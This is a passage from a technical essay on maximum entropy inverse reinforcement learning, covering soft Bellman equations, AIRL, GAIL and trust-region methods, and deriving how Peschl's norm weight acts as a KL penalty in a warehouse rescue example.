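Let V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(f(s,a)). The numbers exp(f(s,a) − V(s)) then sum to one over the actions, so they form a probability distribution, and the expression above equals

V(s) − KL(π(·|s) || exp(f(s,·) − V(s)))

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policy equals exp(f(s,a) − V(s)), so this policy achieves the highest possible value, V(s).

One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward and also leads to a next state s′ from which the agent can achieve V(s′). The agent can't know which next state it will get, so it takes the average. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and it repeats back to the start:

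Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations. They take the log of the summed exponentials of Q, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest Q. The two results are close when one action is far better than the rest. In the example, Q is 1 for the safe route and 0 for the dash, so V is ln(e + 1) = 1.313 and the policy dashes with probability exp(0 − 1.313), or 27%. If there is a discount factor γ, it multiplies the average of V, which Levine shows is equivalent to the episode ending with probability 1 − γ after each step.

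The 2008 backward pass is almost the same calculation. In the present notation, it uses

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + ln Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

The log of an average exponential is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so this version can overestimate the value of an uncertain action but never underestimate it. The two quantities are equal when an action has only one possible result or when all its results are equally good.

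The policy also resembles the action-by-action model that had label bias, but it uses soft Q, which includes every continuation, instead of Q*, the reward of the single best continuation. On the three-route map, the shared road's soft Q is ln 2 higher than the separate road's, which makes the three routes equally likely.

### Learning from people who face risk

Ziebart and colleagues derived the equations by maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching condition. The reward weights and the gradient had the same form as before. Ziebart and colleagues describe the problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer say that in general it isn't. They differ because the answer depends on the choice of variables. The problem is convex in the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences, but not in the separate action probabilities, which multiply together over an episode.

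The 2008 formula can match the demonstrations by changing the odds of random outcomes as well as people's choices, while the causal model can change only the choices. Suppose people dash 27% of the time, as the causal model predicts with a weight of 1 on these payoffs. Their average payoff is 0.731. Fitting the causal model to that average recovers the weight of 1. Fitting the 2008 formula gives a weight of about 0.03, because any larger weight would make dashes turn out well too often and push the predicted average payoff above 0.731. A designer who trusted the 0.03 would conclude that people barely mind hitting a worker.

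Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, when states appear one at a time from known dynamics, the maximum causal entropy model has the lowest worst-case log-loss over all behaviour consistent with the feature averages. Log-loss is the penalty for giving low probability to what happens. They say that approaches that maximise another entropy and average over future states lack this guarantee. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the principle into a general technique for decisions, games and control problems in which information arrives over time.

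The helicopter experiment tested how well the causal model copes with poor demonstrations. The demonstrations were five flights of 100 steps each, recorded in a simulator with random dynamics, using a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning had its usual trouble with imperfect demonstrations, and the best controller for its learned costs performed badly under the true costs. The causal model matches the demonstrators' average performance by design. The best controller for its learned costs performed better than the demonstrations, and with quadratic costs like these it can never perform worse. The comparison didn't include the 2008 formula, so it is evidence about learning from noisy demonstrators, not about that formula's optimism.

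### The closest policy to the norm distribution

Whatever the policy, the world's transition probabilities determine where each action leads. In the example, a robot that dashes with probability q has a clear run with probability q/2 and a collision with probability q/2. Under p_f those probabilities are 0.909 and 0.0003. No policy can reproduce p_f, because the two probabilities are equal for every value of q. An exact match is possible only if all the states an action might lead to have the same V, and all the possible starting states do too.

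Some policy must still come closest. The log-probability of a trajectory under π, minus its log-probability under p_f, is

ln π(τ) − ln p_f(τ) = Σₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ) + ln Z

The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel. Averaging over the policy's own trajectories gives

KL(π||p_f) = ln Z − (expected learned reward + causal entropy)

Because Z doesn't depend on the policy, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the learned reward plus causal entropy, so the closest policy is the soft-optimal one. Levine describes this as finding the best match to the maximum-entropy distribution when the agent can change its policy but not the dynamics.

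The soft Bellman equations also show how much divergence is left. Write π* for the soft-optimal policy and V₀ for the average of V over starting states. Substituting f(s,a) = ln π*(a|s) + V(s) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) into the last formula makes all the V terms cancel except V₀, which leaves

KL(π||p_f) = (ln Z − V₀) + KL(π||π*)

No policy can remove the bracketed term. It is zero in a deterministic world with a fixed start, where the agent can match p_f exactly. In the example it is 3.40 − 1.31 = 2.09. A robot that always takes the safe route has a divergence of 2.40, and one that dashes 91% of the time has a divergence of 3.01. Since the bracketed term is the same for every policy, a KL penalty for departing from p_f ranks policies in the same order as a penalty for departing from π*. The optimism in p_f therefore does not harm the penalty if f itself was learned with the causal model.

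This depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The policy that minimises KL(p_f||π) matches the action probabilities of p_f, so it dashes 91% of the time. This divergence is an average over trajectories drawn from p_f, in which the smoke is nearly always clear.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had derived these equations two decades earlier by a different route. Their dynamic discrete choice models infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how these models relate to IRL. In the central model, which Rust published in 1987, a person's reward for an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person knows and the observer doesn't. The shocks follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, so the expected value of the best option is a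 log-sum-exp. The person always takes the best action, but to the observer the choices look random, with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities.

A person facing the smoke in this model dashes whenever the private shocks favour the dash by more than one point, which happens 27% of the time. The average shock attached to the chosen option is 0.582, which equals the causal entropy of the choice. Adding the average reward of 0.731 gives 1.313, the V of the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to these models, provided that the shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, add to the reward, and are independent over time once the state is known.

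The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust say that the entropy bonus in IRL expresses a direct preference for randomising, which they see no clear reason for people to have. In their own field, the randomness reflects only the observer's ignorance of the person's reasons. Gleave and Toyer treat it as a way to model mistakes. All three interpretations give the same probabilities, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell them apart, but the difference matters for a robot that is supposed to learn a norm. If people sometimes walked past a worker because they had seen another rescuer coming, a soft-optimal robot that doesn't record rescuers would walk past just as often, but regardless of whether a rescuer was coming. The independence assumption also rules out lasting private reasons, such as those of a person who always stops to help.

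### Crowds and unending tasks

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the causal model to a setting where the standard equations are harder to solve. Each person in a very large crowd responds to the overall distribution of everyone else and maximises the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting and no final step.

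Discounting normally guarantees a solution, because each pass through the soft Bellman equations multiplies any error in V by at most γ. Without discounting, an error that adds the same constant to every V never shrinks. Alkır and colleagues assume that all states and actions share some minimum amount of transition probability, and subtract it. The remaining probabilities sum to less than one, and the missing part shrinks errors as a discount would. They then prove that gradient methods for learning the reward converge. The learned policies closely matched the experts' in two numerical examples, one about the spread of malware and one about consumer choice. The theory assumes that the experts' long-run feature averages and the crowd's distribution are given, but in practice the learner would have to estimate both from data.

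## How is the reward learned when trajectories cannot be enumerated?

Each gradient step in maximum entropy IRL needs the feature counts that the current reward predicts, so an algorithm has to solve the soft Bellman equations and simulate the resulting policy every time the reward changes. In the three-tile grid this takes a few additions. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so its states cannot be listed, and the transition probabilities for a plate sliding into a dish rack are unknown. The gradient can also be computed from the partition function Z, but for the arm Z is an integral over every motion it could make. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) calls computing Z the main computational challenge of the approach.

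### Neural rewards on small maps

On a small map, solving the control problem at every step is affordable, and the reward can be more flexible than a weighted sum of features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead, which is a function with many adjustable weights θ. The gradient then has two factors:

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ [demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s] × ∇f(s), summed over states s

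The term in brackets is again the mismatch between demonstrations and model. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network, computes the second factor. With a reward of zero everywhere, the model robot chooses between its two actions with equal probability and spends an average of 1.125 steps on the goal tile, while the inconsistent demonstrators averaged 1.5. The error for that tile is +0.375, so the update adjusts the network's weights to raise the tile's reward.

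Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on 32-by-32 grids, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one test, a cell was good if it was near objects of two particular colours and bad if it was near only the first. A weighted sum of distances can't express this rule, and the original linear method did poorly. The network matched the best existing nonlinear method but needed more demonstrations. In a harder test, the reward depended on whether exactly four or exactly five of the nine surrounding cells were blue, and the network did best. Norms often have this conditional form, such as a norm that it is fine to run in a warehouse unless someone is carrying something.

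A neural network's reward isn't linear in its parameters, so the training problem is no longer convex and two runs can end with different rewards. The extra flexibility can also make predictions worse when data are scarce. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using 18 recorded trajectories for training. A reward with 15 parameters, based on distances in a curved space, predicted the paths better than a neural reward with 1,601. This is weak evidence for the curved space because there were only four test trajectories. The 2008 method and the 2015 network are evidently still used as baselines.

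### The exact method at the scale of the world's roads

Solving the control problem at every step can scale well beyond 32-by-32 grids when the world is deterministic and each state has few exits. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned a routing reward from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states, compared with about 300,000 in the Pittsburgh study. They split the world into regions with separate rewards, compressed the road graph, and started each backward pass from the highest-reward path to the destination, which a fast graph search can find. Their algorithm also reduces computation by treating the driver as random for a fixed number of steps and then as following the single best route.

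Worldwide, the model predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, up from 42.8% for travel time plus hand-set penalties. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters. Little of the improvement came from the new algorithm. In the smaller set of cities where they compared methods, travel time plus hand-set penalties predicted 42.7% of driving routes exactly, maximum entropy with a linear reward predicted 45.2%, and maximum entropy with a neural network plus a separate adjustment for each road segment predicted 50.1%. The new algorithm, with the same neural network and segment adjustments, predicted 50.3%.

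The segment adjustments had 360 million parameters, enough to correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment.

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy because one reward per road segment works for every destination, whereas a policy needs different action probabilities for each. They can also compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search.

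### Estimating Z from samples

A robot that has no model of its own dynamics has to estimate Z from experience. Write f(τ) for the total learned reward of a trajectory, and let q be any distribution that the robot can sample from. In a deterministic world,

Z = Σ exp(f(τ)) = E_q[exp(f(τ))/q(τ)]

This is importance sampling, in which the robot draws trajectories from q, and dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often q produces each one. Suppose the robot in the grid tosses a fair coin, so that q is 1/8 for every trajectory, and both reward weights are 0.549 as before. Each LLL contributes 8 × 1.732 = 13.9, each LRR contributes 24.0 and each RRR contributes 41.6. The average of these contributions over many episodes approaches the true Z of 22.39.

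A poor choice of q can make the estimate very inaccurate. A robot that goes left with probability 0.9 produces RRR once in a thousand episodes on average, and each occurrence contributes 5,196. After a hundred episodes, there is a 90% chance that RRR has never occurred, so the estimate omits a trajectory that makes up 23% of Z. The ideal q is the maximum-entropy distribution, exp(f(τ))/Z, because every sample then contributes exactly Z, but this is the distribution the robot was trying to find.

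Boularias and colleagues sampled from a fixed baseline policy. In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues instead improved the sampler and the reward together. The robot tries the task a few times, the algorithm updates the reward using all the samples so far, and a reinforcement learning step then adjusts the sampler to the new reward. That step minimises KL(q||p_f), so it maximises learned reward plus entropy. By the end of training, the sampler is also a policy that performs the task.

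Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Suppose the demonstrations are all RRR and a small batch of samples happens to contain only LLL. The estimated Z then doesn't depend on the reward of RRR, so the algorithm can raise that reward without limit and the fit appears to keep improving. If the samples include RRR, raising its reward also raises the estimated Z.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A hand-written cost function for this task produced fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, and the relative-entropy method of Boularias and colleagues never did. In the second task, pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and the relative-entropy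 method 10%. Guided cost learning failed completely at pouring when a simpler linear cost replaced the neural network. Success at pouring fell to 34% when Finn and colleagues kept only the learned cost and trained a new policy on it.

### From a sampler to a classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that guided cost learning is a particular kind of GAN, in which the agent is the generator and the demonstrations are the real samples.

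If demonstrations have distribution p and the agent's trajectories have distribution q, the optimal discriminator outputs p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary GAN has to learn this ratio because nobody can compute q for an image generator. An agent's action probabilities are known, however, so its discriminator needs to learn only p. Finn, Christiano and colleagues gave p the maximum-entropy form exp(f(τ))/Z and fitted Z as an extra parameter. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is then the importance-sampling estimate, and the gradient for f is the maximum entropy IRL gradient. This design also means that the best f no longer depends on the agent's current policy.

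The paper reported no experiments with this discriminator. When other researchers built it, the agent trained with it learned only the simplest of four simulated control tasks, because a classifier of whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the agent a noisy signal.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Those researchers were Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their remedy was to classify single steps. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is the method Peschl later used to learn norms. Its classifier estimates the probability that an action a in state s came from a demonstration:

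D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

Here f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the agent's own probability of taking the action, which the algorithm simply fills in. Training minimises the usual loss for a two-way classifier:

Loss = −E_demo[Σₜ log D(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ log(1 − D(sₜ,aₜ))]

The first average is over demonstrations and the second is over the agent's episodes. The loss is low when D is near one on demonstrated steps and near zero on the agent's steps. The agent then receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward for each step, which is the log of the odds that the step came from a demonstration. Substituting the definition of D gives

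log D = f − log[exp f + π]

log(1 − D) = log π − log[exp f + π]

The awkward last term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

(The background section of the paper prints this difference with its sign reversed, but the algorithm and the appendix have it right.) Averaged over the agent's own episodes, the total is

E_π[Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)] + E_π[−Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

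The first term is the expected learned reward and the second is the causal entropy, so an agent trained to fool the classifier maximises their sum. As before, this minimises KL(π||p_f), and Z does not need to be computed. The cancellation requires both logarithms, because an agent that receives only log D is left with the term that would otherwise cancel and so optimises a different objective.

Suppose that in the starting state demonstrators go left 80% of the time and right otherwise, while the agent goes left 50% of the time. A perfectly trained classifier gives left a D of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 and right a D of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286. The agent's rewards are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for left and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for right, so it learns to go left more often. Its average reward is −0.223, which is minus the KL divergence of its policy from the demonstrators' policy. When the agent also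 goes left 80% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both actions.

The algorithm repeatedly runs the agent, trains the classifier, computes the new rewards, and improves the policy with any reinforcement learning method. Fu and colleagues proved that the classifier's gradient matches the maximum entropy IRL gradient when the agent is soft-optimal for the current f, but in practice the agent takes only a few learning steps between classifier updates. The algebra above holds for any f throughout training, but f is the right reward for the demonstrations only if the whole procedure converges.

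### What f equals at the optimum

At the optimum the agent behaves like the demonstrators and D is one half everywhere. That requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), where π_E is the demonstrators' policy, so

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

This also equals the advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), by the soft Bellman equations. In the example, f is ln 0.8 for left and ln 0.2 for right. The exponentials of f sum to one over the actions, so V is zero at every state, Z is one, and p_f is exactly the distribution of trajectories that the demonstrators would produce. The optimism about random outcomes also disappears. If people dash through the smoke 27% of the time, 27% of the trajectories under p_f contain a dash, and half of those trajectories end in a collision.

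But an f like this describes what demonstrators did in one environment. If someone rewired the robot so that the "left" command moved it right, f would still give "left" a higher reward, and the robot would move away from the worker. The underlying ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ can be any function of the state. The best policy stays the same because gains on entering a state cancel against losses on leaving it. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which Φ is in the learned reward, and a Φ that was harmless in the original environment can cause harm when the dynamics change.

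Fu and colleagues therefore introduced a second form of the classifier, in which

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward and depends only on the state, while the network h represents the shaping. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function V, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the world is deterministic, and the states are linked through chains of states that share a possible predecessor. It also proves that a reward that gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. Without discounting, the h terms cancel over an episode except at its two ends, so g and the shaped reward f define the same distribution over trajectories if all episodes share the same start state and the same end state.

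In random worlds with 16 states, the state-only form recovered the true reward. The action-based form recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it did little better than random behaviour once the transition probabilities changed. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact robot. When nothing changed, the state-only form did worse than the action-based form on the Half-Cheetah running task, scoring 891.9 against 1,839.8. Restricting the reward to states also rules out norms about how to act, such as not shoving someone aside, unless the state records the shove.

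### Copying without a reward

The copied policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced a year before AIRL. GAIL also trains an agent against a classifier, but the classifier is an ordinary network with no f or π built into it. Ho and Ermon described imitation as matching occupancy, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. They pointed out that exact matching would be a mistake with limited data, because the agent would have to avoid every situation missing from the demonstrations.

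*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL's objective as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies minus a weighted causal entropy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their even mixture, so it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, whereas an AIRL agent's KL(π||p_f) has no upper bound.

When GAIL succeeds, its classifier outputs one half for every state and action, so adding that output to a task reward would only add a constant. For this reason, Osa and colleagues do not fully classify GAIL as IRL. AIRL's classifier also ends at one half, but it still contains the learned function f. The two methods imitate about equally well. With 50 demonstrations each, GAIL scored 1,358.7 and AIRL 1,238.6 on the intact four-legged robot, while GAIL scored 1,642.8 and AIRL 1,839.8 on Half-Cheetah.

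### Trust regions in place of a contest

Recent work mostly tries to avoid training the agent against a classifier, which is unstable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that the leading alternatives all maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, the same goal as the original 2008 method. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo et al., 2026) returns to the original procedure of updating the reward and then finding its soft-optimal policy, but avoids solving the control problem from scratch after each reward update.

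Suppose the old policy π_old is soft-optimal for the old reward r_old, and an update proposes a new reward r_new. The algorithm searches only for a policy close to π_old, which is much cheaper. With a penalty of weight η on departures, the policy maximises

E_π[Σ r_new] + H(π) − η KL(π||π_old)

where H is the causal entropy and the KL term sums the divergences between the two policies' action probabilities. Expanding the KL term gives E_π[Σ (r_new + η log π_old)] + (1 + η)H(π). Dividing by 1 + η shows that the cautious policy is fully soft-optimal for a different reward, (r_new + η log π_old)/(1 + η). And since log π_old equals r_old apart from shaping, that reward is equivalent to

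r_old + (r_new − r_old)/(1 + η)

So the algorithm keeps the cautious policy and shrinks the reward update to match. With η = 3, it takes a quarter of the proposed step. The policy and the reward then match exactly after every iteration, whereas in AIRL they match only at the end of training. The method still uses a classifier to estimate how much more often demonstrators visit a state-action pair than the agent does, but a more accurate classifier always helps, while a perfect one typically causes adversarial training to fail.

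Diwan and colleagues compared the method with GAIL, AIRL and other imitation methods on eight simulated tasks, including walking and running with a humanoid robot, using 20 random seeds for each. They report an aggregate score 2.4 times that of the best existing methods. Results against AIRL varied by task. The method had a higher normalised score than AIRL on the four-legged robot (0.91 against 0.59) but a lower one on the one-legged Hopper (0.49 against 0.68). When they froze each learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, the method scored higher than AIRL on both, with 0.63 against 0.10 on the four-legged robot and 0.36 against 0.12 on Hopper.

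The proof of steady improvement assumes exact estimates, which neural networks don't provide. The version that performed best also departs from the theory by limiting policy change in each state rather than on average. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like its predecessors, can't distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in the training environment.

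## How does adding the learned reward to a task reward become a KL penalty?

Peschl's warehouse robot has a task reward r₀, which a designer wrote, and a learned reward f, which AIRL fitted to demonstrations of someone going to the lost workers. A norm weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the share of each, and Peschl trains the policy to maximise

J(π) = E_π[Σₜ λ(f(sₜ,aₜ) − ln π(aₜ|sₜ)) + (1−λ) r₀(sₜ,aₜ)]

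This is the AIRL objective when λ = 1, so the robot imitates the demonstrators, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the task when λ = 0. Peschl states that for λ between 0 and 1, the robot optimises r₀ subject to a KL penalty for departing from the norm distribution p_f. The 2021 abstract does not include the derivation, which is short.

### The penalty inside the objective

The part of the objective that λ multiplies is the expected learned reward plus the causal entropy. The world's transition probabilities are the same in π(τ) and p_f(τ), so they cancel in the KL divergence between the two, and the earlier formula for that divergence rearranges to

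E_π[Σₜ (f(sₜ,aₜ) − ln π(aₜ|sₜ))] = ln Z − KL(π||p_f)

Write R₀(τ) for the total task reward of a trajectory. Substituting into J gives

J(π) = (1−λ) E_π[R₀(τ)] − λ KL(π||p_f) + λ ln Z

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and we don't need to compute Z. The identity holds for every policy, including a half-trained one, and for any f, however badly AIRL has learned it. The identity is therefore no evidence that f represents norms.

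Dividing by 1−λ gives the task return minus β times the divergence, with β = λ/(1−λ). Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a master's thesis from later the same year, writes the objective in this form. (The thesis uses λ for the share of the task reward, the reverse of the abstract.) For working out the best policy, it is easier to divide by λ and maximise

k E_π[R₀(τ)] − KL(π||p_f), where k = (1−λ)/λ

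One extra point of task return offsets k units of divergence (nats, if the logarithms are natural). When λ = 0.5, k is 1, and when λ = 0.1, k is 9.

### The best policy when actions have certain results

Suppose the world is deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. Define a new distribution by multiplying each probability in p_f by the exponential of k times the task reward, and then rescaling so that the total is one:

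p_λ(τ) = p_f(τ) exp(k R₀(τ)) / Z_k, where Z_k = Σ p_f(τ′) exp(k R₀(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives k R₀(τ) = ln p_λ(τ) − ln p_f(τ) + ln Z_k. If we average this over the policy's trajectories and subtract KL(π||p_f), the terms in ln p_f cancel, leaving

k E_π[R₀(τ)] − KL(π||p_f) = ln Z_k − KL(π||p_λ)

The right side is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is the one whose trajectories follow p_λ. Such a policy exists because both rewards are sums over steps. Since p_f is proportional to the exponential of the total learned reward, p_λ is proportional to the exponential of the total of f + k r₀. So p_λ is the maximum-entropy distribution for the combined reward, and solving the soft Bellman equations gives a policy whose trajectories follow it.

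*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity in the opposite direction, to add a new requirement to a trained policy whose reward is unknown. If the old policy is soft-optimal, its log-probabilities equal its reward up to a shaping term. Training on the new reward with a KL penalty for diverging from the old policy then gives the soft-optimal policy for the sum of the unknown reward and the new one. The KL penalty must have the same weight as the entropy bonus in the old policy's objective.

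Their reading raises the question of why Peschl's method needs f. At AIRL's optimum, f is the logarithm of the demonstrators' action probabilities, so the objective is the task return minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrators' policy. A policy copied directly from the demonstrations could provide the same penalty. The case for learning a reward therefore depends on how well f generalises to situations the demonstrators rarely or never faced.

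### Three paths through the warehouse

Suppose the robot has three possible paths. The rescue path collects all the workers and never reaches the goal tile. The goal path goes to the goal tile and ignores the workers, and the mixed path does some of each. The total learned rewards for the rescue, mixed and goal paths are 2, 0 and −3, and their total task rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the probability of each path under the best policy.

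| Norm weight λ | k | Rescue path | Mixed path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (norm distribution) | 0 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.230 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.260 | 0.705 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

At λ = 0.5, the exponents are 2, 1 and −1, and their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 10.48, gives the second row. Without the constant λ ln Z, this policy scores 0.108, from an average task return of 0.330 and a divergence of 0.114. A robot that followed the norm distribution exactly would have no divergence but a task return of only 0.130, and would score 0.065. A robot that always took the goal path would have a task return of 2 but a divergence of 5.13, and would score −1.57.

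For a general λ, the exponents are 2, k and 2k − 3. The mixed path becomes the most likely once λ falls below 1/3 (k > 2), and the goal path does once λ falls below 1/4 (k > 3). A modest change in λ can therefore switch the robot from mostly rescuing people to mostly ignoring them.

Some compromise paths aren't the most likely at any weight. If the mixed path had a learned reward of −1 instead of 0, it would be more likely than the rescue path only for k above 3, and more likely than the goal path only for k below 2. The thesis makes the similar point that the best policy under a hard limit on norm violations may be one that no weighted sum of the two rewards would select.

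The two switching points depend on the units of the rewards. If the designer gives ten points instead of one, the robot's task is the same, but the switching points move to λ = 0.83 and λ = 0.77. At λ = 0.5, the robot then takes the goal path 99.9% of the time. So a reader who is told "we gave the norms half the weight" can't predict the robot's behaviour without knowing the scale of both rewards.

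In Peschl's abstract, a norm weight of 0.1, which is a k of 9 by the abstract's formula, produced a robot that both saved people and spent time on the goal tile. In Peschl's thesis, which used another version of the same warehouse, the equivalent norm weight was about 0.8, or a k of 0.25. In that version, the goal tile was worth 0.1 points per step.

The scale of f is harder to control than that of r₀, because nobody chooses it. In theory the demonstrations determine it, since each extra point of learned reward has to multiply a trajectory's probability by e. But Peschl found that with fewer demonstrations, the learned rewards were larger in absolute value and varied much more between training runs on the same data. Peschl attributes this to overfitting by the classifier and warns that even a slight change in the demonstrations can make a previously tuned λ useless.

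### What the penalty punishes

KL(π||p_f) depends on how improbable the robot's chosen behaviour is under the norm distribution. It is 0.13 if the robot always takes the rescue path, 2.13 if it always takes the mixed path, and 5.13 if it always takes the goal path. The robot can therefore avoid the mixed path entirely and still have a small divergence, although the norm distribution includes that path 12% of the time. The reverse divergence, KL(p_f||π), would be infinite for a robot that always takes the rescue path.

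This order suits a norm that permits several courses of action, because the robot may settle on one of them. But the penalty is a price and never a prohibition. As long as f is finite, every trajectory that the world allows has some probability under p_f, and enough task reward can make any of them the likeliest. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂,

ln [p_λ(τ₁)/p_λ(τ₂)] = ln [p_f(τ₁)/p_f(τ₂)] + k [R₀(τ₁) − R₀(τ₂)]

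The goal path's log-probability is initially five nats below the rescue path's, but the goal path earns two more points, so it becomes the more likely of the two once k exceeds 2.5.

The penalty also depends on how rare a behaviour is among the demonstrators, not on how harmful it is. For the inconsistent demonstrators in the three-tile grid, the most likely trajectory was RRR, which leaves the worker in the fire. A robot that always follows RRR has a divergence of 1.46 from their distribution. A robot that always rescues the worker and then goes to the goal tile (LRR) has a divergence of 2.01, so it receives a larger penalty.

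The KL penalty also penalises predictable behaviour when there are many acceptable options. If the norm distribution is spread evenly over 100 harmless trajectories, always choosing the same one gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, almost as much as the goal path in the example. The best policy avoids this penalty by varying its behaviour roughly as the norm distribution does.

This order is also more practical, because the robot can estimate an average over its own trajectories from its own experience, whereas the reverse order needs samples from p_f. The choice also affects results. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that an earlier robot-control paper reported minimising the KL divergence in one order while its public code minimised it in the other, and that the two perform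 notably differently.

### The same penalty one step at a time

The identity for J also holds when actions have random outcomes, because the transition probabilities cancelled whatever their values. The closed form for the best policy doesn't carry over, because p_λ may require favourable outcomes to be more likely than they are in the environment. We can still rewrite the trajectory penalty as a sum of penalties on single decisions.

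Let π* be the soft-optimal policy for f alone, and V₀ its average soft value at the start. The trajectory divergence is KL(π||π*) plus a constant, ln Z − V₀. Since π and π* act in the same world, their transition probabilities cancel too, and only the differences between their action probabilities remain:

KL(π||p_f) = E_π[Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) || π*(·|sₜ))] + (ln Z − V₀)

Substituting this into the objective gives

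J(π) = (1−λ) E_π[R₀(τ)] − λ E_π[Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) || π*(·|sₜ))] + λV₀

The robot's penalty in each state it reaches depends on how far its action probabilities are from those of π*. Bad luck doesn't directly add to the penalty, but it can lead the robot to states where it departs from the norm policy.

In the smoke example, π* dashes 27% of the time. Suppose the dash also earns one point of task reward because it saves time, and λ = 0.5. The best policy is soft-optimal for f + r₀. The dash now has an average combined reward of 1, the same as the safe route, so the robot dashes half the time. Its task return is 0.5 and its divergence from π* is 0.12. Multiplying the probabilities in p_f by exp(k R₀), as in a deterministic world, would give the dash a probability of 96%, because under p_f the smoke is already nearly always clear.

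Serra-Gomez and colleagues use the step-by-step form to train simulated robots. Their reference policy comes from a planner, which simulates many noisy action sequences and gives more weight to those with higher returns. They report that robots learned faster and ended with better performance when the penalty had intermediate strength than at either extreme. But their planner pursues the same goal as the robot, so staying close to the reference policy also improves the robot's performance on the task. Peschl's reference policy comes from demonstrators who neglected the goal tile, so staying close to it usually reduces the task return.

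### Matching the entropy bonus and the discount

The derivation needs the entropy bonus to have the same weight as f. Suppose it has a weight of α instead of λ. The same algebra then gives

(1−λ) E_π[R₀(τ)] − α KL(π||p′) + a constant, where p′ is the norm distribution for the reward (λ/α)f

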